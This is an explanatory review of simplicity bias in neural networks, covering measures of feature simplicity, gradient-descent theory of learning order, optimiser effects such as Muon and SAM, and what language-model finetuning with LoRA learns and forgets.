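# Simple and complex features in neural network learning, and what language model finetuning learns and forgets

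## What makes a feature simple, and what finetuning changes

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns sooner than complex ones, or to rely on them more. Researchers first saw it as a benefit, because it helps explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data. Later work linked it to some of their failures. Researchers also use it as one way to explain what a language model learns when it is finetuned on a small body of specialist text.

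*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that must tell white swans from bears. It can use colour, which takes a very simple rule and works on most pictures but fails on polar bears, or shape, which takes a complicated rule and is almost always right.

A feature is a property of the input that helps predict the output, such as the colour or shape of an animal in a picture, or the topic of a text. A feature's predictivity is how accurately it predicts the label by itself. Suppose the training set has pictures of 500 swans and 500 bears, and 50 of the bears are polar bears. The rule "white means swan" gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right, so colour has a predictivity of 95%. Shape might have a predictivity of 99%.

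A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In the Arctic, where every bear is white, the colour rule's accuracy on an even mix of swans and bears drops to 50%, which is chance. A simple feature need not be spurious. If all bears were brown, colour would be an excellent way to tell them from swans. Many papers call spurious features "shortcuts". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and proposes one that requires comparing the feature with a second feature.

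Reliance is how far a network's output depends on a feature. Shah and colleagues measure it by scrambling the feature. In the swan example, they would give each picture a colour drawn at random from another picture, so that colour carries no information about the label, and then test the network again. A fall in accuracy to 50% would mean the network was relying on colour alone, and no change would mean it was ignoring colour. Some reliance on a weaker feature can be sensible, so in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) subtract the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier and count only the excess as bias.

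The last basic term is capacity: how much a set of trainable parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, can store or compute.

### Seven ways to be simple

Researchers agree that colour is a simpler feature than shape, but they define "simpler" in at least seven ways.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary (the line or surface separating the classes) that achieves the best accuracy available from that feature. For example, one cut along a brightness scale separates white from dark. If the classes alternate in k stripes along the scale, the boundary needs k − 1 cuts. This measure is exact, but it works only on synthetic data. For real images, they had to argue by analogy, treating handwritten digits as the simple feature and photographs of vehicles as the complex one.

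A second measure of simplicity is frequency. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and a simple function is made mostly of slow waves, so its output changes gradually as the input changes. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the average of a function's frequencies, weighted by amplitude. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses "simple" in the same sense, and found that networks fitted low frequencies first even when the high ones had larger amplitudes.

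Simplicity can be defined by the statistics of the data, with simple features being those that depend on low-order statistics. The first-order statistic of a class is its mean, the second-order one is its covariance (how pairs of inputs vary together), and higher orders involve three or more inputs together. A network that separates swans from bears by average brightness needs only the means. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks learn lower-order statistics before higher-order ones during training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) added evidence by editing the low-order statistics of images.

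Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in *Position*, a paper on the science of training, that neither frequency nor statistical order is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They also raise the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that low-frequency, low-order patterns happen to be common, either in nature or because of how people collect data. In that case, a feature would count as simple partly because it is common.

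Sensitivity applies to discrete inputs such as strings of bits. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single bits whose flipping changes the output, and the average over all strings gives one figure for the function. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as a discrete version of smoothness, and notes that measures of this family are mathematically tied to others, such as the depth of the decision tree needed to compute the function. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, carry the idea over to real models by randomly perturbing individual tokens, the word fragments or image patches that a transformer takes as input. (The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models.)

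Description length is the most general of the seven. It is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the bits needed to correct the errors the rule leaves in the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total for a model p as

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the model's own description and the sum runs over every training example x with its label y. The swans make this concrete. With no rule at all, 1,000 evenly split labels take 1,000 bits to record. The training set above has 550 white animals, of which 500 are swans, so a good colour rule gives each white animal a 10 in 11 chance of being a swan and calls every dark one a bear. Under that rule the labels take about 242 bits, plus the few it takes to state the rule. A shape rule would cut the 242 bits a good deal further, but it would take far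 more bits to state.

A predictor's description length depends on the language used to describe it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats "complexity measure" and "description language" as interchangeable terms. Short descriptions are scarce in any language, since at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, but the language determines which predictors have them. Marty and colleagues concede the same point in a footnote, where they say that the length depends on the learner, which may have prior knowledge of the task built into it. Description length is also hard to compute for a neural network, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) instead uses the degree of a polynomial fitted to the network's outputs along paths between data points.

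One crude description language lists parameters, using a fixed number of bits for each. By the resulting sixth measure, a feature is simple if a network can acquire it by changing few parameters. Finetuning experiments can test this version most directly.

The seventh is ease of extraction. A network turns each input into lists of internal numbers, called representations, and a feature is simple in this sense if a small additional model can read it off them. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, freeze a network, train a linear decoder on one of its layers and report the decoder's accuracy. Accuracy alone can mislead, because the decoder may memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore counts the bits needed to transmit the labels given the representations, which also captures the effort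 of extraction. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measures extractability with the same count. Hermann and colleagues call a closely related property availability. It is hard to measure separately from predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the true label.

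### Where the measures disagree

These measures are often correlated. Teney and colleagues found close correlations between frequency, polynomial order and compressibility in untrained networks with random weights. But the measures can also diverge, as a very small example shows.

The parity of two bits, also known as exclusive or, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It can be stated in one short sentence, yet no linear rule computes it. A linear rule outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To output 0 for (0,0), it must have b ≤ 0. To output 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), it must have w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as this sum, so it is also positive and the rule wrongly outputs 1 for (1,1).

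| Measure | Parity of two bits |
|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Two cuts needed; one always fails |
| Frequency | High: as x₁ + x₂ goes 0, 1, 2, the output goes 0, 1, 0 |
| Low-order statistics | The class means are identical; the covariances differ |
| Sensitivity | The maximum: either flip changes the output, on every input |
| Description length | Very short |
| Trainable parameters | Few: two hidden units are enough |
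| Ease of extraction | Trivial if the product x₁x₂ is already represented, impossible for a linear decoder if only x₁ and x₂ are |

Parity, in the last row, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so a network that already computes the product x₁x₂ for some other purpose can get parity with a linear rule. Whether the same function is simple therefore depends on what the network already computes.

The disagreement gets worse with longer strings. Parity of N bits can still be described in one sentence, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that it has simple representations, valid at every input length, in several formal languages that theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. But transformers have great trouble learning it, while recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes a string one symbol at a time, learn it easily. So even how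 hard a function is to learn depends on the learner as well as the function.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, sharpened the result by counting the strings on which no single flip changes the output. Parity has none, and they prove that on long enough inputs a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function that has many strings of low sensitivity. Their theorem also rules out the function that copies the first bit, which looks about as simple as a function can be and which, according to Hahn and Rofin, transformers learn well. The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the experiments use inputs of ordinary length. The copying function is ruled out even though its average sensitivity is only 1, which is a reason not to rely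 on any single measure.

### Three separate claims

People who write about simplicity bias tend to conflate three claims: that networks learn simple features sooner, that simple features need less capacity, and that networks rely on simple features alone, even when a complex feature would improve their predictions. Tiwari and Shenoy's method assumes that simple features come early, but they caution that the terms "simple", "spurious", "early-layer" and "early-learned" do not correspond one to one, although writers often use them interchangeably.

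A transformer can represent parity but fails to learn it, so a feature that takes little capacity to store can still be slow to learn. Greater capacity also need not change a network's preference for simple or complex functions. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, making an untrained network wider increased what it could represent but left the typical complexity of its functions unchanged.

The first claim does not imply the third either. The image classifiers that Refinetti and colleagues trained first learned simple features, the means and covariances, and then learned to use higher-order statistics too. Shah and colleagues did find networks that ignored complex features entirely, when trained on datasets built to contain both simple and complex features.

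Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Snapshots taken during training can show what a network learns first, and a fast drop in training error is relevant only to that claim. To measure how much capacity a feature needs, researchers have to limit how many parameters can change and see what the network still learns. Testing whether the network relies on a feature requires scrambling that feature, or using test data on which the two features predict different answers.

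### From pretraining to finetuning

So far the networks have mostly started from nothing. Language models reach most of their users after at least two rounds of training. In pretraining, a model processes an enormous collection of text and learns to predict each next token from the ones before it. Its loss on a text of T tokens is the average surprise,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

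and training adjusts the parameters to make this smaller. Perplexity is the same quantity on a friendlier scale, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking evenly among eight tokens. In base 2 that is 3 bits per token, and the sum over the whole text is the data part of the description length above.

Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller or more specific dataset. Domain finetuning continues next-token prediction on text from one field, such as biomedical abstracts. Suppose the loss on new abstracts falls from 3.0 to 2.5, which lowers perplexity from about 20 to about 12. The model may have learned that a certain drug inhibits a certain enzyme, or it may only have raised the probability of words like "patients" and "cohort" regardless of context. Because the loss is averaged over tokens,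 it doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

Finetuning can also make a model perform worse on earlier data or tasks, which researchers call forgetting. How much a model appears to forget again depends on the measure. After finetuning on biomedical abstracts, a model might assign newspaper text a lower probability than before, which raises its loss on that text, but still answer general-knowledge questions correctly.

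To study how much capacity a change needs, experimenters vary the number of parameters that training can adjust, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the weight changes made in finetuning have a low intrinsic rank, meaning that they act along only a few directions. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds to it a scaled product AB of two thin matrices. If W is d by d, then A is d by r and B is r by d, where r is the rank the experimenter picks. Only A and B are trained. B maps the layer's d inputs to r numbers, and A maps those r numbers to d outputs.

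Full finetuning of W trains d² numbers, while LoRA trains 2dr. With d = 4096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up about a million bits, so the update to W can store no more than that. Across 128 such matrices, LoRA trains 8.4 million numbers and full finetuning trains 2.1 billion.

However, an update that stores little information can still have a large effect. If a pretrained model already has a direction in its representations that tracks "this is a medical text", a rank-1 update with 8,192 numbers can amplify that direction and shift the probability of thousands of words at once. He and colleagues cite experiments on instruction tuning (finetuning on examples of requests and answers) in which LoRA shifted the model's token predictions less than full finetuning did and concentrated the shift in places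 such as the openings of sentences.

As with parity, whether a feature is simple depends on the network's starting point. A network pretrained on millions of animal photographs may well contain a few numbers that track body shape. The shape rule is then one linear cut on those numbers, just as the colour rule is one linear cut on raw pixels. Zhang and Wu argued in 2024 that a language model finetuned on a specialist corpus learns topic and style like simple features and facts like complex ones. But pretraining already covers a great many topics and styles, while the facts in a specialist corpus may be new to the model. Rapid change during finetuning could therefore mean that the model has learned something simple, or that it has re-weighted something it already represented. If topic and style are simple in themselves, a network with no pretraining should also learn them quickly. If they are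 quick to learn only because they are familiar, the advantage should shrink for a style absent from the pretraining data.

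## Theory of why gradient descent learns some features sooner

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate, η, sets the step size. Nothing in this rule refers to simplicity, so any preference for some features over others must result from the updates themselves. Theorists can calculate these updates exactly in small enough models.

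### Networks with a fixed kernel

The easiest case to analyze is a network whose parameters barely move during training. Its output then changes in proportion to the changes in its parameters, and a single matrix, the kernel K, describes the whole process. For each pair of training inputs, K gives how much a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. If e is the vector of errors on the training inputs and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent turns e into e − ηKe.

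An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that a gradient descent step shrinks without changing its shape. Each step multiplies the pattern by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so about exp(−ηλt) of it remains after t steps. At ηt = 1, about 98% of a pattern with λ = 4 is gone, compared with 63% of one with λ = 1.

Smooth patterns usually have the large eigenvalues. For example, an even number of inputs might be spaced around a circle, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. If all the errors are equal, correcting one point also reduces its neighbours' errors, and λ = 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. If the errors alternate in sign around the circle, correcting one point increases its neighbours' errors, and λ = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The smooth pattern therefore decays nine times as fast.

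This is the usual explanation of spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit low frequencies before high ones. Rahaman and colleagues measured it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and Xu and colleagues call it the frequency principle. Noise in data is often concentrated in high frequencies, so stopping training early leaves much of it unfitted.

Infinitely wide networks, suitably scaled, keep their initial kernel throughout training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* notes that the initial kernels of commonly used architectures strongly favour simple functions. In this regime, the architecture, initial weights and inputs determine which patterns the network will learn quickly before it sees any labels.

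In networks of ordinary size the kernel changes during training. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, trained small networks to fit a sine curve and tried to reconstruct their outputs from the recorded changes in their parameters. Reconstructions that used the parameters' effects at initialisation got steadily worse as training went on, while those that updated the effects during training stayed nearly exact for the first 20,000 passes through the data. A separate fixed-kernel model still predicted the fitted curve, so on an easy task a fixed kernel can predict the final function without correctly describing how training reaches it. On harder tasks it can get the final function wrong too. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, call the theory of the fixed-kernel regime essentially complete, but note that some functions are learnable only when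 the kernel can change.

### The two-layer linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves a case in which the kernel does change. The network multiplies its input by two weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the output depends on the product of the two matrices.

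The task splits into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength s is the size of the correlation between the two. Since the correlation is an average over the training data, a pattern that rarely appears tends to have a small s.

For a single mode, the two matrices reduce to two numbers, a and b, and the network has learned the mode to the extent u = ab. The loss is ½(s − ab)², so gradient descent gives

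τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where the time constant τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

The factor s − u is the remaining error, which also drives learning in the fixed-kernel case. The factor u is new. It appears because each weight scales the other's gradient, so while both are tiny, neither moves much. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

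u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)),

which reaches half strength at t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀). With τ = 1 and a starting value u₀ = 0.01, two modes of strength 4 and 1 develop as follows.

| Time | Strong mode (s = 4), share learned | Weak mode (s = 1), share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% |
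| 3 | 100% | 80% |

In a fixed-kernel network with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the slower pattern would already be 16% learned when the faster one was half learned. In the two-layer network here, the slower pattern is only 4% learned at that point, so the network comes much closer to learning its features one at a time.

The size of the starting weights controls how sharp this separation is. With u₀ = 0.0001, the weak mode is only 0.14% learned when the strong one reaches half strength. With u₀ = 0.5, the weak mode is already at half strength before training starts, so it reaches that point before the strong one.

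In the same equations, a network that already represents an input pattern can learn a weak mode sooner than it would learn a stronger one from scratch. Suppose earlier training has left the first weight at a = 1, so that the network represents the pattern, but b = 0, so that the pattern does not yet affect the output. A mode of strength 1 then reaches half strength at about t = 0.60. When training starts from u₀ = 0.01, the same mode takes 2.30 and the strength-4 mode takes 0.75.

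Practical training adds noise, because each step uses a random sample of the data. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise slows the learning of each mode but doesn't change the order in which the modes are learned. Their derivation assumes that the layers start out balanced and aligned with the modes, but the pattern also held in experiments that relaxed both conditions.

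### From saddle to saddle

At a = b = 0 both gradients are zero, but raising a and b together would lower the loss, so this point is a saddle. With two modes, there is another saddle where the network has fully learned the strong mode but none of the weak one. In the example above, the loss starts at about 8.5, falls to 0.5 once the network has learned the strong mode, and reaches zero once it has also learned the weak one. If u₀ is 0.0001, the loss stays close to 0.5 from about t = 2 to t = 3.

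Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The network stays near a saddle while the loss barely changes, then escapes along the direction that grows fastest and drops to the next saddle. Bantzis and colleagues compare this to a greedy algorithm that finds the best fit a very restricted network can achieve and loosens the restriction only when that fit is not good enough.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the idea to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Here, a function is simple if a few hidden units can express it, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text). A large network might behave like a small one for a while because two neurons with identical weights receive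 identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. With the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, each extra working neuron can add a bend to the function, so this notion of simplicity is close to the count of linear pieces used by Shah and colleagues.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved a version of this for two-layer classifiers. When the initial weights are small enough, the neurons that matter early in training cluster around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of neurons. The other neurons grow so slowly that they contribute almost nothing, so adding neurons does not make the learned function more complicated at this stage.

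Deep nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a network with smooth activations takes to leave its first saddle. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary scale, the escape time is proportional to

- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- 1/(Γε^(r−2)) for r ≥ 3.

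Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average product of target and input. Shrinking ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the escape time by 1.5 when two layers are small, by 10 when three are, and by 100 when four are. The network's total depth changes only the constant in front. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, setting that constant from a single measurement for each r gave close predictions of the remaining escape times.

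The theorem requires Γ to be positive, which rules out parity. If the two bits are written as ±1, their parity is x₁x₂ (up to sign), and the average of its product with either bit is zero. So at leading order, a network near the origin gets no signal about parity.

Rawal and DeWeese also found that when the network has a single output, all the features in the target leave the first saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance, rather than one at a time. Near the origin the network is almost linear and responds only to E[yx], which for a single output is one vector that combines contributions from every feature. Staged learning in the linear example requires several outputs, so that the correlation between inputs and outputs has several independent modes. A language model has one output per token in its vocabulary, so it could learn in stages.

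For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues proved that the fastest escape from the origin is nearly rank-one in the deeper layers, so those layers pass on essentially a single pattern. A few early layers may be more complicated. They conjecture that the network gradually adds patterns as it passes later saddles, as linear networks do, but their proof covers only the first escape.

### Gradient starvation

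In the linear example the modes do not interact, so learning the strong one does not affect how the weak one is learned. But real features often overlap. Colour and shape both predict whether an animal is a swan, so once a network uses colour, it has less error left to learn shape from. Pezeshki and colleagues studied this effect, which they call gradient starvation.

The swans and bears of the previous section show how large this effect is. In a classifier trained with logistic loss, each example pushes on a feature's weight in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. At the start, that probability is ½ for each of the 1,000 animals. If we assume for simplicity that shape always predicts the right label, the total push towards using shape is 500. After the network has learned colour, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1/11 on the 500 swans, 10/11 on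 the 50 polar bears and almost 0 on the 450 dark bears. The total push towards shape falls to about 91, less than a fifth of what it was, and half of that comes from the polar bears.

Without polar bears, the push would shrink towards zero as the network grew more confident in colour. Rawal and DeWeese remark that the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned when training stops. A feature that the network would have learned later can therefore be absent, which is one way the order in which a network learns features can affect which ones it relies on. The later feature's absence is not inevitable if the training data includes examples on which the simple feature fails.

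*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A model can often predict a token from a memorised phrase, a syntactic template, the style or the topic. The loss falls as soon as one of these cues predicts the token, even if the model has learned nothing about the meaning. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not measure which features its models used.

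This argument applies less well to facts. When a language model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If topic alone raises the probability of the word "patients" from 0.01 to 0.6, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.4, so other features that predict the word get a weaker training signal. If the correct token is instead the name of a particular enzyme, and topic raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the gradient only falls from 0.9999 to 0.99. Learning the topic of a corpus therefore barely reduces the training signal for its facts. If facts are learned late, the more likely reasons are that each one appears rarely or that it needs more of the network's capacity.

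### The optimiser changes the order

The results so far concern plain gradient descent or its noisy version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. A parameter with small gradients can then move about as fast as one with large gradients, which should narrow the gap between strong and weak features. Several papers, including *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), argue that SGD has a stronger simplicity bias than Adam, which makes the networks it trains more likely to rely on spurious features.

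Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, treats the update to each weight matrix as a sum of components in independent directions and makes them all the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon on the two-layer linear network. In this version, both weights of every mode grow at the same constant speed, so their product u grows as t², and a mode of strength s takes a time proportional to √s to learn. A mode of strength 4 takes twice as long as a mode of strength 1, so the weaker feature is learned first, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger one first.

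They then trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, each with a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. When the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the SGD network more often predicted the digit's label, and the Muon network more often predicted the pixel's. As they made the pixel brighter, the advantage shifted from SGD to Muon, because the pixel became the dominant feature and SGD learned it first.

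A single pixel is a far simpler feature than the shape of a digit by most of the measures in the previous section, but SGD favoured the digit while the pixel was faint. SGD learned the stronger signal first, so the earlier papers' advice on spurious features holds only when the spurious feature is the stronger one.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a disadvantage to learning everything at once in another experiment. They gave a linear network seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all sharing one underlying rule, and trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairings. When trained with SGD, the network learned the shared rule and got the unseen pairings right. With the simplified Muon, it reached the same training loss but memorised the pairings separately. They report a similar failure in a two-layer transformer, which extended what it had learned to related new data when trained with SGD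 but not when trained with Muon.

A third alternative is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a slightly worse set of weights, a distance ρ uphill from the current ones. This steers training away from narrow minima. Gangavarapu and colleagues compared it with gradient descent in a simplified attention model whose task was to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The features are the directions along which the inputs vary, and λ is the variance along a direction. Early in learning a feature, its weight v follows

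τ dv/dt = λ²v² under gradient descent, and
τ dv/dt = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v under SAM.

The extra term matters most while v is small. Strong features have a small final weight, so all their growth happens in the range where SAM slows them most, and the learning times become more even. In these equations SAM slows every feature, the strong ones by a larger factor, although the paper's introduction describes it as speeding up the complex features.

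### Evening out learning speeds in language models

SAM is slow and memory-intensive. Finetuning the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 with a variant of SAM took more than six times as long as with the standard optimiser AdamW (a version of Adam) and used about twice as much memory. Gangavarapu and colleagues therefore tried to get the same effect by changing the data.

They used MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 maths problems with worked answers. They first trained a very small model, Pythia-70M, on it for a third of a pass and sorted the examples into two groups by how the loss on each one changed. They added extra copies of the group whose loss fell more slowly, about 38% of the examples, to the training set. They then finetuned four larger models with LoRA at rank 128 for three passes and tested them on six sets of maths questions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

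| Model | Original data | Random examples repeated | Early-learned examples repeated | Late-learned examples repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2 | 28.3 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3 | – | – | 20.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.5 | – | – | 58.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18% is Gemma's relative improvement, or 3.2 percentage points. The other models gained between 1.2 and 1.8 points. With Muon in place of AdamW, Phi-2 rose from 57.2 to 58.0. The random control is the most useful part of the design because it shows that longer training alone does not explain the gains.

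The gains are small and uneven, though. Phi-2 improved by 5 points on one test set and lost 2.2 on another. For each condition, the experimenters reported the late checkpoint with the best average on the test sets themselves, so differences of about a point are hard to trust. In repeated runs with the same selection method, Phi-2's average was 57.3, not 58.0.

The link to simplicity bias is also indirect. An example may be slow to learn because it needs a complex feature, because its format is rare, or because its answer is wrong. The experiment shows that repeating late-learned examples helps somewhat on maths, but confirming that it helps for the reason the theory gives would require measuring features directly.

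### What the proofs assume

Apart from the fixed-kernel results, these theories assume that weights start close to zero, and most treat training as a continuous flow rather than separate steps. The attention results also simplify the model. Gangavarapu and colleagues and Dragutinović and colleagues both remove the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, and the theorem about SAM covers only the early growth of each feature in rank-one heads. None of these papers proves that a full transformer, trained with Adam to predict the next token, learns its features in order of strength.

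Finetuning departs further from the theory's assumptions, because a pretrained model's weights are far from zero. LoRA comes closest to the theory, since it trains a product of two matrices, as the linear network does. But LoRA normally starts with random values in the first matrix, which is applied to the input, and zeros in the second, which produces the output. The second matrix then has a gradient from the first step, so training does not begin at the saddle where both matrices are zero. LoRA is closer to the mode with a = 1 and b = 0, which had no plateau and for which what the network already represented mattered more than the strength of the feature.

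## Theory of why simple functions are preferred, and when complex ones win

A network can get every training example right and still do almost anything on new ones. With seven yes-or-no inputs, for example, there are 128 possible input strings. If the training set contains 64 of them, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit it and differ only on the other 64. On average, these functions do no better than guessing on the unseen strings. Trained networks usually do much better than that when the true rule is simple, so something must bias them towards simple functions.

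### Most parameter settings compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, offered an explanation for the preference for simple functions that hardly involves training. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A search that stopped at the first setting to fit the data would usually find a function with many settings.

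Even in a single unit with random weights, each simpler function is more likely than each more complex one. Suppose the unit has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, where w₁, w₂ and b are random numbers between −1 and 1. Half the time, the absolute value of one of these numbers exceeds the sum of the other two absolute values. That number alone then determines the output, and the unit computes one of six functions that use at most one input. The other half of the time, it computes one of eight functions that need both inputs. Each of the six simpler functions therefore has a probability of 1/12, and each of the eight others 1/16. No single unit can compute the other two of the 16 possible functions, parity and its opposite.

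Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote out its 128 outputs as a string and estimated how far a Lempel-Ziv method, related to the one in zip files, could compress it. All the frequent functions were simple. They estimated that the functions' probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude by extending a fitted curve, since 10 billion samples can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude.

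A general result about input-output maps predicts this pattern. It caps the probability of a function f at

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's approximate complexity and a and b depend on the network. The cap means that a complex function can't be common, but it doesn't prove that simple functions are common, which is why the sampling was necessary.

Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, the network may still be more likely to express a complex function, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, point out that if a function's probability P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), this growth cancels the fall in probability, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If P(f) fell only as 2^(−0.8K),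 functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

Earlier work could not show that the bias towards simple functions made networks generalise, because it could not vary the bias. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using the tanh activation function and drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, random networks produced all levels of complexity about equally often. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but random networks nearly always computed complex ones. After training on 64 of the 128 strings, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on the rest when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

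Larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the results largely without training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about 0.1%. They multiplied this probability by how often random networks produce functions of each level of complexity, and the result predicted well how complex the functions found by trained networks were.

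### How closely gradient descent follows random sampling

The argument matters for real networks only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. Randomly chosen weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers approximated the random sampling with a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide random network.

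About 10³⁰ labellings of the test images were possible. Training and random sampling had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. For a given labelling, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Both methods got about 98% of the test images right, so some overlap was inevitable. But 166,751 labellings have three errors or fewer, so good accuracy alone doesn't explain why both methods concentrated on the same few.

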